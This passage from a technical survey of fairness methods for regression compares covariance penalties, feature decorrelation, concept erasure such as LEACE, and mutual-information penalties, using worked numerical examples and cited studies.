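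Berk and colleagues measured how much the penalties increased prediction error on six data sets, two of which had numerical outcomes (violent crime rates in US communities and prison sentence lengths). Their "price of fairness" is the lowest average squared error achievable when the penalty is reduced to a chosen fraction of its original value, divided by the error of the unconstrained model. As that fraction shrank, the price rose steadily for the crime data but only mildly for the sentencing data. On each of these two data sets, the group and individual penalties gave almost identical results.

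As the fairness weight grew, every model in Berk and colleagues' study approached the best constant prediction. This is unavoidable with the individual penalty, but the group penalty imposes only one linear equation on the model's weights and leaves them otherwise free. The group-penalty models likely approached a constant because the training loss also included a term that shrinks all weights to prevent overfitting. Berk and colleagues tuned this term by cross-validation, and its strength increased with the fairness weight. They also found the group penalty more prone to overfitting than the individual one, so it sometimes had the worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness on new data, even though in theory it should reduce accuracy less.

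### What a linear model needs beyond equal averages

Suppose the features are jointly normal within each group, with average m₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁ in group 1, and m₀ and Σ₀ in group 0. A linear prediction wᵀX is then also normal in each group, so its average and variance determine its whole distribution. A penalty on the mean gap or the covariance pushes towards

wᵀ(m₁ − m₀) = 0.

Independence also requires equal variances,

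wᵀΣ₁w = wᵀΣ₀w.

If the two groups' feature covariance matrices are equal, their predictions have equal variance for any weights, and the penalty is enough to ensure independence when the features are normally distributed within each group. A developer can check whether the matrices are equal before training by comparing the groups' feature variances and correlations. Real features are rarely normal, though, and for other distributions equal averages and variances do not guarantee independence.

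If the matrices differ, the second condition can be very restrictive. With the lender's single feature, it becomes 100w² = 25w², which only w = 0 satisfies. So no linear model that gives this feature the same nonzero weight in both groups can make predictions independent of A. The same is true of many features if every weighted sum of them varies more in one group than in the other.

With two features, there may be useful solutions, but they are harder to find. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal averages in both groups, with variances of 4 and 1 in group 1, and 1 and 4 in group 0. The condition becomes 4w₁² + w₂² = w₁² + 4w₂², so the weights must be equal or opposite. Weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (1, 0) produces variances of 4 and 1. The solutions form two crossing lines, which are not a convex set, whereas the solutions of the mean condition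 form a plane.

*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) describes an attempt to add a covariance constraint to a linear classifier because the constraint on averages was "fairly weak". A standard convex approximation of the covariance constraint was also weak and did not consistently affect fairness or accuracy.

### One extreme prediction can balance a group

Suppose all 100 people in group 0 receive a prediction of 50. In group 1, 99 people receive 49 and one person receives 149. Both groups average 50, so the mean gap, the covariance and the group penalty with k = 1 are all zero. Yet a lender with a cutoff of 50 approves everyone in group 0 and only one person in group 1. The KS distance between the two groups' predictions is 0.99.

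This pattern is central to a criticism of covariance constraints in classification. With the cutoff moved to 49.5, everyone in group 0 is at a distance of 0.5 from it, while group 1 has 99 people at −0.5 and one at 99.5. Both groups average 0.5, but their acceptance rates are 100% and 1%. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 people from a census data set and found that tightening the covariance limit did not affect the gap in acceptance rates unless they restricted the model's complexity. They explain that a complex model can satisfy the limit by changing the distances of a few selected people.

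In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that people unusually far from the decision boundary made up 7.6% of the census data, 5.1% of the COMPAS data on reoffending and 0.8% of a bank's marketing data. The classifiers accepted almost all of them. Yao and colleagues argue that these outliers widen the gap between the covariance and the true disparity and make the results unstable.

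These findings carry over to regression only in part, because they depend on the training loss. The logistic loss, common in classification, barely changes when an accepted person with a positive outcome moves further from the boundary. Squared error rises steeply as a prediction moves away from the true outcome. Suppose all 100 people in group 1 have a true outcome and a prediction of 49, and the developer must raise the group's average prediction to 50. Raising everyone's prediction by 1 adds 1 to the group's average squared error, while raising one person's by 100 adds 100, so squared-error training would produce the first. Under absolute error both options add 1, so training could produce either. Even with squared error, the pattern can arise without any correction. If one person in group 1 has a true outcome of 149 and the others 49, accurate predictions already satisfy the constraint,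 and the penalty doesn't change them.

Lohaus and colleagues also show that adding a constant to every score can change the acceptance gap without changing the covariance. In regression, this is the same as moving the cutoff, which opens or closes the lender's approval gap while the covariance stays at zero.

Yao and colleagues replace the distance with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, before comparing group averages. One outlier among 100 people can then move the average by at most 0.01. On their three data sets, this penalty reduced the acceptance gap more than the unbounded alternatives, with comparable accuracy and less variation between runs. In the example above, a steep sigmoid centred on 49.5 gives group averages of about 0.99 and 0.02, so a penalty on their difference would detect the problem. But the developer must know the cutoff in advance, and the penalty is no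 longer convex.

Recent work on such approximations still mostly concerns classification. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports that accurate non-convex approximations make it easier to impose a chosen limit on the disparity. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which minimising an approximate objective leads to the same yes/no decisions as minimising the exact one. The conditions concern the slopes of the accuracy and fairness terms at the decision boundary and require the two terms to be compatible. The guarantee covers only which side of one boundary each person falls on, so it does not ensure that a regression model's predictions have the same distribution in two groups.

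### Where an average is enough

The strongest practical argument for these penalties is that they are easy to optimise. G is linear in the weights of a linear model, so G² is convex, and adding it to the squared error keeps the problem convex. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, and with squared error the solution has a closed form. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) contains a similar closed form for the case where the developer has only probabilities for the protected attribute.

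Penalties for stricter criteria are harder to keep convex. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) describes a convex approximation of a parity measure. The approximation takes about five seconds to compute for 2,000 observations but tends to underestimate the violation. A slower method that starts from this approximation and computes the measure exactly produced much fairer models.

Averages also take less data to estimate than whole distributions. With 100 people in each of the lender's groups, the estimated mean gap has a standard error of 1.1 points, while individual predictions have standard deviations of 5 or 10 points. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution have an average KS distance of about 0.12, not far below the lender's true 0.16, so a developer who penalises the KS distance on so few people would mostly be penalising noise. Averages lose this advantage when a few extreme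 predictions dominate them.

The mean gap is also in the units of the prediction, so people without statistical training can understand it. If women pay 12 euros more than men on average for the same insurance plan, and the insurer has 10,000 female customers, those women together pay 120,000 euros more than they would at the men's average. Boonen, Fan and Quan use this kind of measure when they compare women's and men's average premiums.

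Equal averages are enough when somebody pools the predictions before they affect anyone. Suppose a government pays each clinic the sum of its patients' predicted costs, and the lender's two distributions describe those predictions for two groups of patients. A clinic with 1,000 patients from group 0 and a clinic with 1,000 from group 1 would each expect 50,000, and their totals would typically vary by only 0.3% and 0.6%, so the difference in spread would hardly matter. It would matter if the government instead gave each patient a care budget equal to their prediction, because far more patients in group 1 would receive very small budgets.

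## Removing correlation from the model's inputs

A developer can also remove correlation before fitting the model, by changing the features instead of penalising the predictions. One correction could then serve every later model. If the corrected features were independent of the protected attribute, any prediction computed from them alone would be independent of it too, but most methods of this kind only make the features uncorrelated with the attribute.

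### Residuals and a cap on explained variance

*Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) describes a three-step procedure for linear regression that Komiyama and colleagues proposed in 2018.

1. Regress each feature on A by ordinary least squares and keep the residual U, the part of the feature that A does not explain. With two groups, the regression predicts each group's average, so U is a person's feature minus their group's average.
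2. Fit the outcome on the attribute and the residuals together, Ŷ = b + αA + βᵀU.
3. Limit the share of the predictions' variance that comes from the attribute:

α²Var(A) / (α²Var(A) + Var(βᵀU)) ≤ r.

The denominator equals the variance of Ŷ because A and U are uncorrelated. A cap of r = 1 has no effect, and a cap of r = 0 forces α to be zero.

The salary tool from the previous section adds 6,000 dollars to a salary for each standard deviation of experience or test score. On average, group 1 is ahead by 1 standard deviation in experience and 0.5 in test score. Here α is 9,000 dollars, the whole gap between the groups, and the attribute accounts for 28% of the variance in salaries. A cap of zero removes the 9,000 dollars and keeps both weights at 6,000, which is equivalent to shifting each group's salaries by a constant, as described in that section.

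With a single attribute, the capped share equals the squared correlation between Ŷ and A, so a small cap can still leave a noticeable gap between groups' average predictions. A cap of 1% allows a correlation of up to 0.1. For two equal-sized groups, that is a gap of 0.2 standard deviations of the predictions. If one group makes up only 1% of people, the gap can reach about one standard deviation.

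### The ridge version

Scutari and colleagues point out that a model can meet Komiyama's cap by shrinking α or by increasing β, which raises the denominator. With a 5% cap, the most accurate salary tool does both. It reduces the gap to about 3,590 dollars and raises the pay for each standard deviation of experience or test score to about 6,520 dollars. The constraint on the difference between groups would therefore increase pay differences within each group.

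Their alternative adds a ridge penalty, λα², to the squared error. Because the penalty applies only to the attribute's coefficient, β keeps its least-squares value, and a one-dimensional search finds the λ that meets the cap. In the salary tool, the weights stay at 6,000 dollars and the gap falls to about 3,300 dollars. When the cap is zero, the two methods give the same model.

Scutari and colleagues tested the ridge version on five data sets, covering crime rates, reoffending, incomes, law school grades and German loans. It predicted new cases more accurately than Komiyama's for every positive cap, though the difference was negligible for crime and loans. They also compared the ridge version with a linear model under a covariance limit, which predicted the same value for everyone when the limit was zero. They say this happens because such a model can keep only features that are uncorrelated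 with every attribute. But a linear model can also balance features against one another, as the weights of −1,200 and 2,400 dollars did in the previous section, so the constraint alone does not force identical predictions.

### Bias from penalised residuals

Scutari and colleagues noticed that Komiyama and colleagues' experiments did not follow their own theory. The theory requires residuals from ordinary least squares, but the experiments used ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated effect of A on each feature and therefore removes too little. With one attribute, the share of the original covariance that stays in the residual is

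λ / (λ + Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)²).

For 1,000 people in two equal groups, the sum is 250, so a penalty of λ = 25 leaves 9% of the covariance. A salary tool that dropped A and kept its weights at 6,000 dollars would still set salaries about 820 dollars higher on average for group 1, even though its reported share of variance due to A would be zero.

In a simulation with three features and three attributes, Scutari and colleagues compared the attribute's share of variance with and without this leftover covariance. The two shares differed by 3 to 5% for caps of 0.01 and 0.02 and by up to 16% for a cap of 0.10. The features and attributes were only weakly correlated, and stronger correlation would increase the bias. A developer might choose ridge regression because several attributes overlap so much that least squares becomes unstable. In that case, Scutari and colleagues suggest replacing the attributes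 with a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations of them.

### Why a zero cap does not give independence

Scutari and colleagues state that either a zero cap or zero covariance makes the predictions independent of the attribute. But least squares guarantees only that the residuals have the same average in every group. In the lender's example, the feature X already averages zero in both groups, so subtracting the group averages doesn't change it. The model satisfies the zero cap, but the standard deviation of its predictions is still twice as large in one group as in the other.

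Checking the features one at a time can miss this problem. Suppose two features are both N(0, 1²) in each group, but their correlation is 0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0. Each feature is independent of A, and the residuals equal the features. A linear model that adds the two features gives predictions with variance 3.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. If the features are jointly normal within each group, 14.6% of group 1 and 0.08% of group 0 have a prediction above 2.

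In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) apply the same cap when the developer does not observe the protected attribute. They estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from related features, regress all features on these probabilities, and limit the share of the predictions' variance that the probabilities explain. They call a model with a zero cap fair with respect to the estimated attribute.

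Their theory also shows how much the correction reduces accuracy. Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 within each of two equal-sized groups, its group averages are 0 and 2, and the outcome equals the feature plus noise with a variance of 1. The feature explains two thirds of the outcome's variance before the correction and one third after it. This calculation assumes that the developer knows the true groups and that the feature is normally distributed with the same variance in each. The two distributions then differ only in their means, so the residuals are independent of the attribute. The lender's groups violate the equal-variance assumption.

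### What a nonlinear model does with uncorrelated features

If the features are uncorrelated with the protected attribute, a linear model's predictions are too, but a nonlinear model's predictions may not be. Suppose a feature is N(0, 1²) in group 0 and N(0, 2²) in group 1. Its average is zero in both groups, so decorrelation leaves it unchanged. The table shows the average prediction in each group for four models that use this feature.

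| Prediction | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| X if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| X² | 1 | 4 |
| exp(X) | 1.65 | 7.39 |

A model that outputs the square gives group 1 an average prediction four times as high, and the correlation between its predictions and A is 0.34. The other two nonlinear functions are common in practice. Many neural networks consist largely of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Log-linear regression, a standard model for counts such as insurance claims, predicts the exponential of a weighted sum. Scutari and colleagues extend their method to log-linear regression, but there a cap of zero equalises only the groups' average weighted sums, not their average predicted counts.

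A covariance penalty on the predictions would detect these gaps in the averages. A developer who prefers to correct the inputs could add X² to the features and subtract its group averages too. The averages of X² would then match, but its standard deviation would still be 1.4 in group 0 and 5.7 in group 1. Dividing X by its standard deviation in each group works better here, because the result is N(0, 1²) in both groups, so every function of it has the same distribution in both. This is enough for a single normal feature, but with several features the developer also has to match their correlations, and features that aren't normal can differ in other ways.

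### Linear erasure in neural networks

Large neural networks convert a text or an image into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, from which simpler models then make predictions. Concept erasure edits the representation to remove information about an attribute such as gender. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the smallest linear edit that removes all correlation with the attribute, and called it LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). For two groups, it changes a representation x to

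x − (δᵀS⁻¹(x − m) / δᵀS⁻¹δ) × δ,

where m is the average representation, δ is the difference between the group averages and S is the covariance matrix.

If a developer applies the edit to the salary tool's features and keeps the original weights, the tool gives the same salaries as the previous section's linear regression with equal group averages. The edit increases prediction error more than the residuals of Komiyama and colleagues do, but it does not require A for each new person.

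Belrose and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- The average representation is the same in every group.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with every group indicator.
- No linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every linear function of the representation has the same average in every group.

If all groups have the same average representation, no linear classifier can predict a person's group with a lower loss than the best constant score. To see why, suppose we replace each person's score with their group's average score. This cannot increase the loss, because the loss is convex. Since the classifier is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average representation, so everyone now has the same score. Belrose and colleagues call the last property on the list statistical parity,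 but their definition requires only equal averages.

After LEACE was applied to BERT language model representations of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer recover gender from the edited representations. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in the share whose profession it identified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

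### How a later classifier can leak the attribute

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied classifiers trained on the edited representations. Under a simplified model of these classifiers, one that only answers yes or no cannot leak the attribute. Its answer depends on whether a linear score is above a threshold, so anyone who could infer the group from the answer could have inferred it directly with a linear classifier.

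The argument fails when the classifier chooses among more than two classes. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and each group forms two equally large clusters:

- Group 1 lies around (1, 1) and (−1, −1).
- Group 0 lies around (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. A four-class classifier can still separate the groups if it has one linear score per class, each of which increases towards one of the four clusters, and chooses the class with the highest score. Every score has the same average in both groups, but the chosen class identifies the cluster, and the cluster identifies the group. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever straight boundaries divide the representations into regions that each contain only one group. A numerical prediction can leak the group in the same way. If an insurer charges 400 euros in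 the two classes that contain group 1 and 600 in the other two, the price reveals the group exactly.

In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues on BERT representations of biographies, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers with four to eight classes still recovered almost all of the information about gender. The researchers trained those classifiers specifically to reveal gender, so an ordinary classifier may leak much less. Yes/no classifiers trained to distinguish pairs of professions leaked very little information about gender.

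Nonlinear attackers do not need such a construction to recover the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four vision models and tested 85 pairs of attributes. An attacker's score is how often it ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new photographs, a linear attacker scored between 0.538 and 0.554, which is above chance because of estimation error in the group averages. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

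He and colleagues also studied detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. LEACE lowered a linear model's score from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The linear model's score fell because tubes and collapsed lungs usually occur together, so removing the direction for tubes also removed information about collapsed lungs. An alternative that removes only the tube-related differences between patients with the same diagnosis reduced the linear model's drop from 0.176 to 0.042.

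He and colleagues also tested the regression step from Komiyama and colleagues' procedure, which subtracts the part of each representation that the attribute explains. This subtraction made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the neural network's score by 0.066 to 0.142. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a collapsed lung adds 10 to one number in the representation and a tube adds nothing. In their data, 88% of images with a tube and 11% without one show a collapsed lung, so the group averages differ by 7.7. Subtracting 7.7 from everyone with a tube equalises the averages, but two patients with the same diagnosis now differ by 7.7 if only one of them has a tube.

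### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for full independence between the model's representations and the protected attribute. They train a neural network to edit the representations in several rounds. Each round reduces a kernel measure of dependence, which is zero only under independence, and is meant to preserve information useful for the task. They object that earlier kernel methods applied linear erasure to transformed features, which gives independence only if those features are roughly normally distributed.

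Akbari and colleagues tested the edited representations with several nonlinear attackers and reported the most successful one. The best earlier methods left the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance, whereas Obliviator brought it close to chance on every data set. The cost in task accuracy varied:

- When they used the task labels during erasure, removing race from representations of social media posts barely affected predictions of sentiment.
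- When they did not use the labels and left BERT unchanged, accuracy fell more.
- For representations from the larger model DeepSeek, full erasure of gender with the task labels only mildly reduced accuracy on professions.
- When they made race and sentiment more strongly associated in the data, the trade-off worsened.

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes partly from how a particular model mixes the attribute with other information. Any model will still lose some accuracy if the outcome depends on the attribute, because a perfect prediction would then depend on it too.

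The attribute may still be present even if attackers fail to find it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove a guarantee under explicit assumptions in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to produce an edited representation Z and another to reconstruct the original from Z and the attribute. If the reconstruction is exact and Z is independent of the attribute, Z contains everything in the original except the attribute. In their experiments on biographies, this method preserved more accuracy in predicting professions than Obliviator did at the same level of gender leakage, even when Obliviator used the profession labels.

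The residuals of Komiyama and colleagues satisfy the reconstruction condition, because adding the group average back recovers each feature exactly, but the residuals aren't independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues also assume that everything in the original other than the attribute is independent of it, which often isn't true of people. If men in a data set have more work experience than women, an edit can't both preserve each person's experience and make the result independent of sex. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small violations of the assumption caused correspondingly small losses.

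## Mutual-information penalties

Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's prediction Ŷ reduces uncertainty about their group A. It is zero only when Ŷ and A are independent, so penalizing it should remove the dependence that covariance penalties and decorrelated features leave behind. But developers must estimate it from data, and a common fast estimate detects little more than a difference between group averages.

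### What mutual information measures

Suppose somebody has to guess which group a person belongs to. Without the prediction, the best they can do is to give each group its share of the population, P(A). With the prediction, they can use P(A | Ŷ), the group's share among people who receive that prediction. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the improvement,

I(Ŷ; A) = E[log(P(A | Ŷ) / P(A))],

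where A is the person's actual group. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The mutual information I is zero only if A and Ŷ are independent. If t is the ratio P(A) / P(A | Ŷ), then −I is the average of log t. For any positive t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. The average of t is at most 1, so −I is at most zero. It equals zero only if t = 1 for everyone, which means that P(A | Ŷ) = P(A) at every prediction.

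The maximum mutual information is the entropy of A, which is the uncertainty about A before anyone sees the prediction. For two equal-sized groups it is log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the first section's salary table, treated as a whole population, four of the eight people receive a salary that occurs in only one group, so their ratio is 1 / 0.5. The other four receive 50 or 60, which occur equally often in both groups, so their ratio is 1. The mutual information is therefore half of log 2, or 0.35 nats.

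In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues used mutual information as a penalty for yes/no classifiers. Counts are enough to compute it for these classifiers, but regression requires estimating P(A | Ŷ).

### Estimating it with a classifier

Steinberg and colleagues estimate P(A | Ŷ) by training a second model, a classifier that guesses the group from the prediction alone. Their method has four steps:

1. Count the people in each group to get the shares nₐ/n.
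2. Train the classifier to output ρ(a | ŷ), its estimated probability that a person with prediction ŷ belongs to group a.
3. For each person i, divide the probability that the classifier gives to their actual group by that group's share. Take logarithms and average:

   estimate = (1/n) × Σ log(ρ(aᵢ | ŷᵢ) / (nₐᵢ/n)).

4. Add the estimate to the regression model's training loss with a weight γ. The shares do not depend on the model, so the penalty only needs the average of log ρ.

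The classifier needs refitting at each training step because the regression model's predictions change. A standard classifier such as logistic regression would need an iterative optimization each time. Steinberg and colleagues instead use least-squares regression, which has a closed-form solution, to predict an indicator for each group. Its outputs can be negative, so they apply the softplus function, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones, and then rescale the results to sum to 1.

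In the salary table, the classifier's slope is the covariance of 5 divided by the variance of 400, or 0.0125. Its estimated probability of group 1 is 0.5 + 0.0125 × (Ŷ − 50), which rises from 0.125 at a salary of 20 to 1 at a salary of 90. Without the softplus step, the eight logarithms average 0.16 nats, less than half the true value of 0.35.

### Why the linear version reduces to a covariance penalty

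With the prediction as its only input, the least-squares classifier fits one straight line for each group k, with slope

Cov(Ŷ, indicator of k) / Var(Ŷ).

If all groups have the same average prediction, every covariance is zero and every fitted line is flat. The classifier then gives each person the groups' overall shares as probabilities, so every ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero, even if the groups' prediction distributions differ. This ignores a small stabilising term that Steinberg and colleagues add to the fit.

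Subtracting 20 from every salary in group 1 of the table, as in the second section, lowers the linear estimate of mutual information from 0.16 to zero. But salaries of 40 and 70 now occur only in group 1, and 50 and 60 only in group 0, so the true value is still 0.35 nats.

Logistic regression on Ŷ would not help, because no linear classifier can beat a constant guess when the averages match, as the previous section explained for representations. When the linear estimate is close to zero, it is approximately half the squared correlation between Ŷ and A. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding result for the true mutual information. When two categorical variables depend on each other only weakly, their mutual information is approximately half the sum of several squared correlations, each between a transformation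 of one variable and a transformation of the other. The linear estimate includes only the correlation between the untransformed variables.

Steinberg and colleagues also use a quadratic version, which for independence adds Ŷ² as an input. All the slopes are then zero only if the groups have the same average Ŷ and the same average Ŷ², and hence the same variance. The quadratic version gives a nonzero penalty for the lender's two groups, N(50, 5²) and N(50, 10²), where the linear version gives zero.

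The quadratic estimate of mutual information misses differences in the shape of the groups' prediction distributions. Suppose group 0 has predictions distributed as N(50, 5²), while half of group 1 has predictions of exactly 45 and the other half exactly 55. Both groups have a mean of 50 and a variance of 25, so the quadratic estimate is zero. The true mutual information is at its maximum, because every prediction of exactly 45 or 55 belongs to group 1 and every other prediction belongs to group 0. At a cutoff of 54, a lender would approve 50% of group 1 and 21% of group 0.

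The table gives the values in nats for equal-sized groups, assuming unlimited data and a softplus function with a sharp bend.

| Predictions in the two groups | True value | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(47, 10²) and N(53, 10²) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| N(50, 5²) and N(50, 10²) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| N(50, 5²) and half 45, half 55 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Adding Ŷ³ would not change the last row, because both distributions are symmetric about 50. Adding Ŷ⁴ would, because the average fourth power of the distance from 50 is 1,875 in group 0 and 625 in group 1. A classifier that uses powers of Ŷ up to some degree compares only the averages of those powers. For a linear regression whose features are normal within each group, the quadratic version is enough, because equal averages and variances then guarantee independence. They do not guarantee it for flexible models.

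### Why a classifier can only underestimate

The collapse of the linear version is an extreme case of a general problem. For any classifier ρ, given unlimited data,

E[log(ρ(A | Ŷ) / P(A))] = I(Ŷ; A) − E[log(P(A | Ŷ) / ρ(A | Ŷ))].

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true group probabilities and the classifier's. It is never negative, for the same reason that mutual information is never negative. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and equals it only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces this bound to work by Barber and Agakov in 2003.

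A developer who wants to show that dependence is small needs an upper bound on the mutual information. A lower bound of zero shows only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is always true. In the lender's example, the linear estimate is zero before training begins, so the penalty would not change the model at any weight γ.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, make the same objection to adversarial training, in which one network edits people's data while another tries to recover the protected attribute. They warn that the gap between the bound and the true value can be arbitrarily large when the second network comes from a restricted family, as it must in practice. In their experiments on census and health data, some edited data appeared to hide the attribute from a classifier, but a classifier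 of similar or lower complexity could easily recover it after they rescaled each number to a common average and spread. Some of these methods led to larger gaps in selection rates than a network trained without a fairness constraint.

Adversarial methods usually update the second network only a few steps at a time, so it may lag behind the model it is supposed to check. Steinberg and colleagues avoid this lag with a closed-form fit, which always gives the best least-squares classifier for the current predictions. That classifier is still limited by the chosen inputs.

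Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) use the same estimate for auditing in a companion paper, *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, and acknowledge that a poor classifier and a fair model are hard to tell apart. They simulated 1,000 people whose predictions differed between groups only in how much noise they contained. A nonlinear classifier guessed the group from the prediction with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, yet the estimated mutual information was 8% of its maximum. About 70% of the people belonged to one group, so the classifier could have assigned everyone to that group while still giving different people different probabilities. An auditor who checks only the classifier's accuracy would miss this dependence.

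With finite data, the estimate can be too high or too low. A flexible classifier can fit noise in its training data, which pushes the estimate above the true value. On new data, the estimate can fall below zero, as it did in several of these simulations.

There are two ways to avoid relying on a lower bound:

- **An upper bound.** Gupta and colleagues limit the information in a representation Z of the features by writing I(Z; A) as I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A). They bound the first term from above and the second from below, so the difference is an upper bound. In training, however, they give the second term double weight because this worked better, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.
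- **Counting.** Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, computes mutual information within outcome classes directly from counts, for categorical variables. In large samples this tends to overestimate the dependence, which is the safer error.

To estimate mutual information by counting in regression, a developer could sort the predictions into bins. Without the outcome classes, Xu's formula for the average overestimate becomes (bins − 1) × (groups − 1) / (2n). With 20 bins, two groups and 1,000 people, a model whose predictions are independent of group would score about 0.01 nats on average. Binning also discards any dependence within a bin, so the developer has to balance that loss against the overestimate when choosing the number of bins.

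### Experiments in 2020 and later comparisons

Steinberg and colleagues tested their penalties with a linear regression model on two data sets. The model predicted violent crime in Communities and Crime, which contains 1,994 US communities. The protected group was communities where more than half of the population identified as Black, of which Berk and colleagues counted 227. The model also predicted grades for a random subset of 5,000 law students, with race as the protected attribute. The researchers compared the linear and quadratic versions of their penalties with the group and individual penalties of Berk and colleagues, keeping the rest of the training loss the same. They used slower nonlinear estimators to measure the remaining mutual information on held-out data.

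On the crime data, the quadratic version gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Berk and colleagues' group penalty came close at some weights but never fully reached independence or separation, and the individual penalty did worse. The linear version performed poorly. Steinberg and colleagues attribute this to a systematic bias that arises because the linear classifier cannot model nonlinear relationships. That matches the collapse described above but does not explain why the group penalty, which also compares averages, did better. On the law school data, the linear version mostly achieved both criteria.

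The classifier-based penalties are also fast, with training time that grows in proportion to the number of people. Training time for Berk and colleagues' penalties grows with the square of that number because they compare pairs. In 100 simulated scenarios with known mutual information, the fast estimate was reasonably accurate, though less so than the most computationally intensive methods. Replacing least squares with logistic regression on the same quadratic inputs gave equivalent results but took longer.

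These results come from linear regression models, which suit the quadratic version for the reason given above. They provide little evidence about neural networks, whose predictions can take many shapes.

Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, used the classifier-based estimate of separation (the mutual information between Ŷ and A given the outcome) to compare several fair-regression methods on the same two data sources. On the crime data, the estimate fell from 0.191 without correction to 0.043 with Berk and colleagues' method, 0.046 with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, and about 0.022 with their own, which reweights the training data. Average squared error rose from 0.020 to between 0.023 and 0.024 with these methods. Xi and Yu did not include Steinberg and colleagues' penalty, and their own method was the only one compared that was designed for separation.

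Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a different divergence between the groups' prediction distributions and report better fairness at competitive accuracy on five classification data sets. They argue that their divergence is tighter because it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence when both distributions are normal. That does not make it a stronger guarantee, because a small Kullback–Leibler divergence then implies a small value of theirs, but the reverse need not hold.

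### How large a gap a small value allows

Suppose a developer could compute mutual information exactly and reduced it to 0.01 nats. The largest possible gap between two groups' selection rates follows in three steps.

1. Choose a cutoff z and let B be 1 for people with predictions of at least z and 0 for everyone else. B contains no more information about A than Ŷ does, so I(B; A) ≤ I(Ŷ; A).
2. Let π₀ and π₁ be the groups' population shares and D the gap between their selection rates. The rate in group 1 differs from the overall rate by π₀D, and the rate in group 0 by π₁D.
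3. Pinsker's inequality states that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes/no distributions is at least twice the squared difference between their rates. Averaging over the groups gives I(B; A) ≥ 2π₁(π₀D)² + 2π₀(π₁D)² = 2π₀π₁D².

Rearranging,

D ≤ √(I(Ŷ; A) / (2π₀π₁)).

The bound holds at every cutoff, so it also limits the KS distance between the groups. The table gives the largest gap in percentage points.

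| Mutual information | Equal-sized groups | Smaller group is 10% | Smaller group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.001 nats | 4.5 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 0.01 nats | 14 | 24 | 71 |

A value of 0.01 nats is only 1.4% of the maximum for two groups of equal size, but it allows a gap of up to 14 points. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 and averages 2.8 apart come close to that limit. Their mutual information is about 0.01 nats, and a cutoff halfway between the averages selects about 56% of one group and 44% of the other, a gap of about 11 points. Guaranteeing a gap below 1 point for equal-sized groups requires a value below 0.00005 nats, far smaller than the error of about 0.01 in the binning example.

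Gupta and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for any decision rule, but theirs allows a gap of about 28 points at 0.01 nats. They limit the gap by the total absolute difference between the two distributions, although half of that total is enough. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* still uses their result to limit the disparity of every model later built on a representation. Xu proved a more general version, which limits the covariance between any bounded function of the prediction and any bounded function of the attribute.

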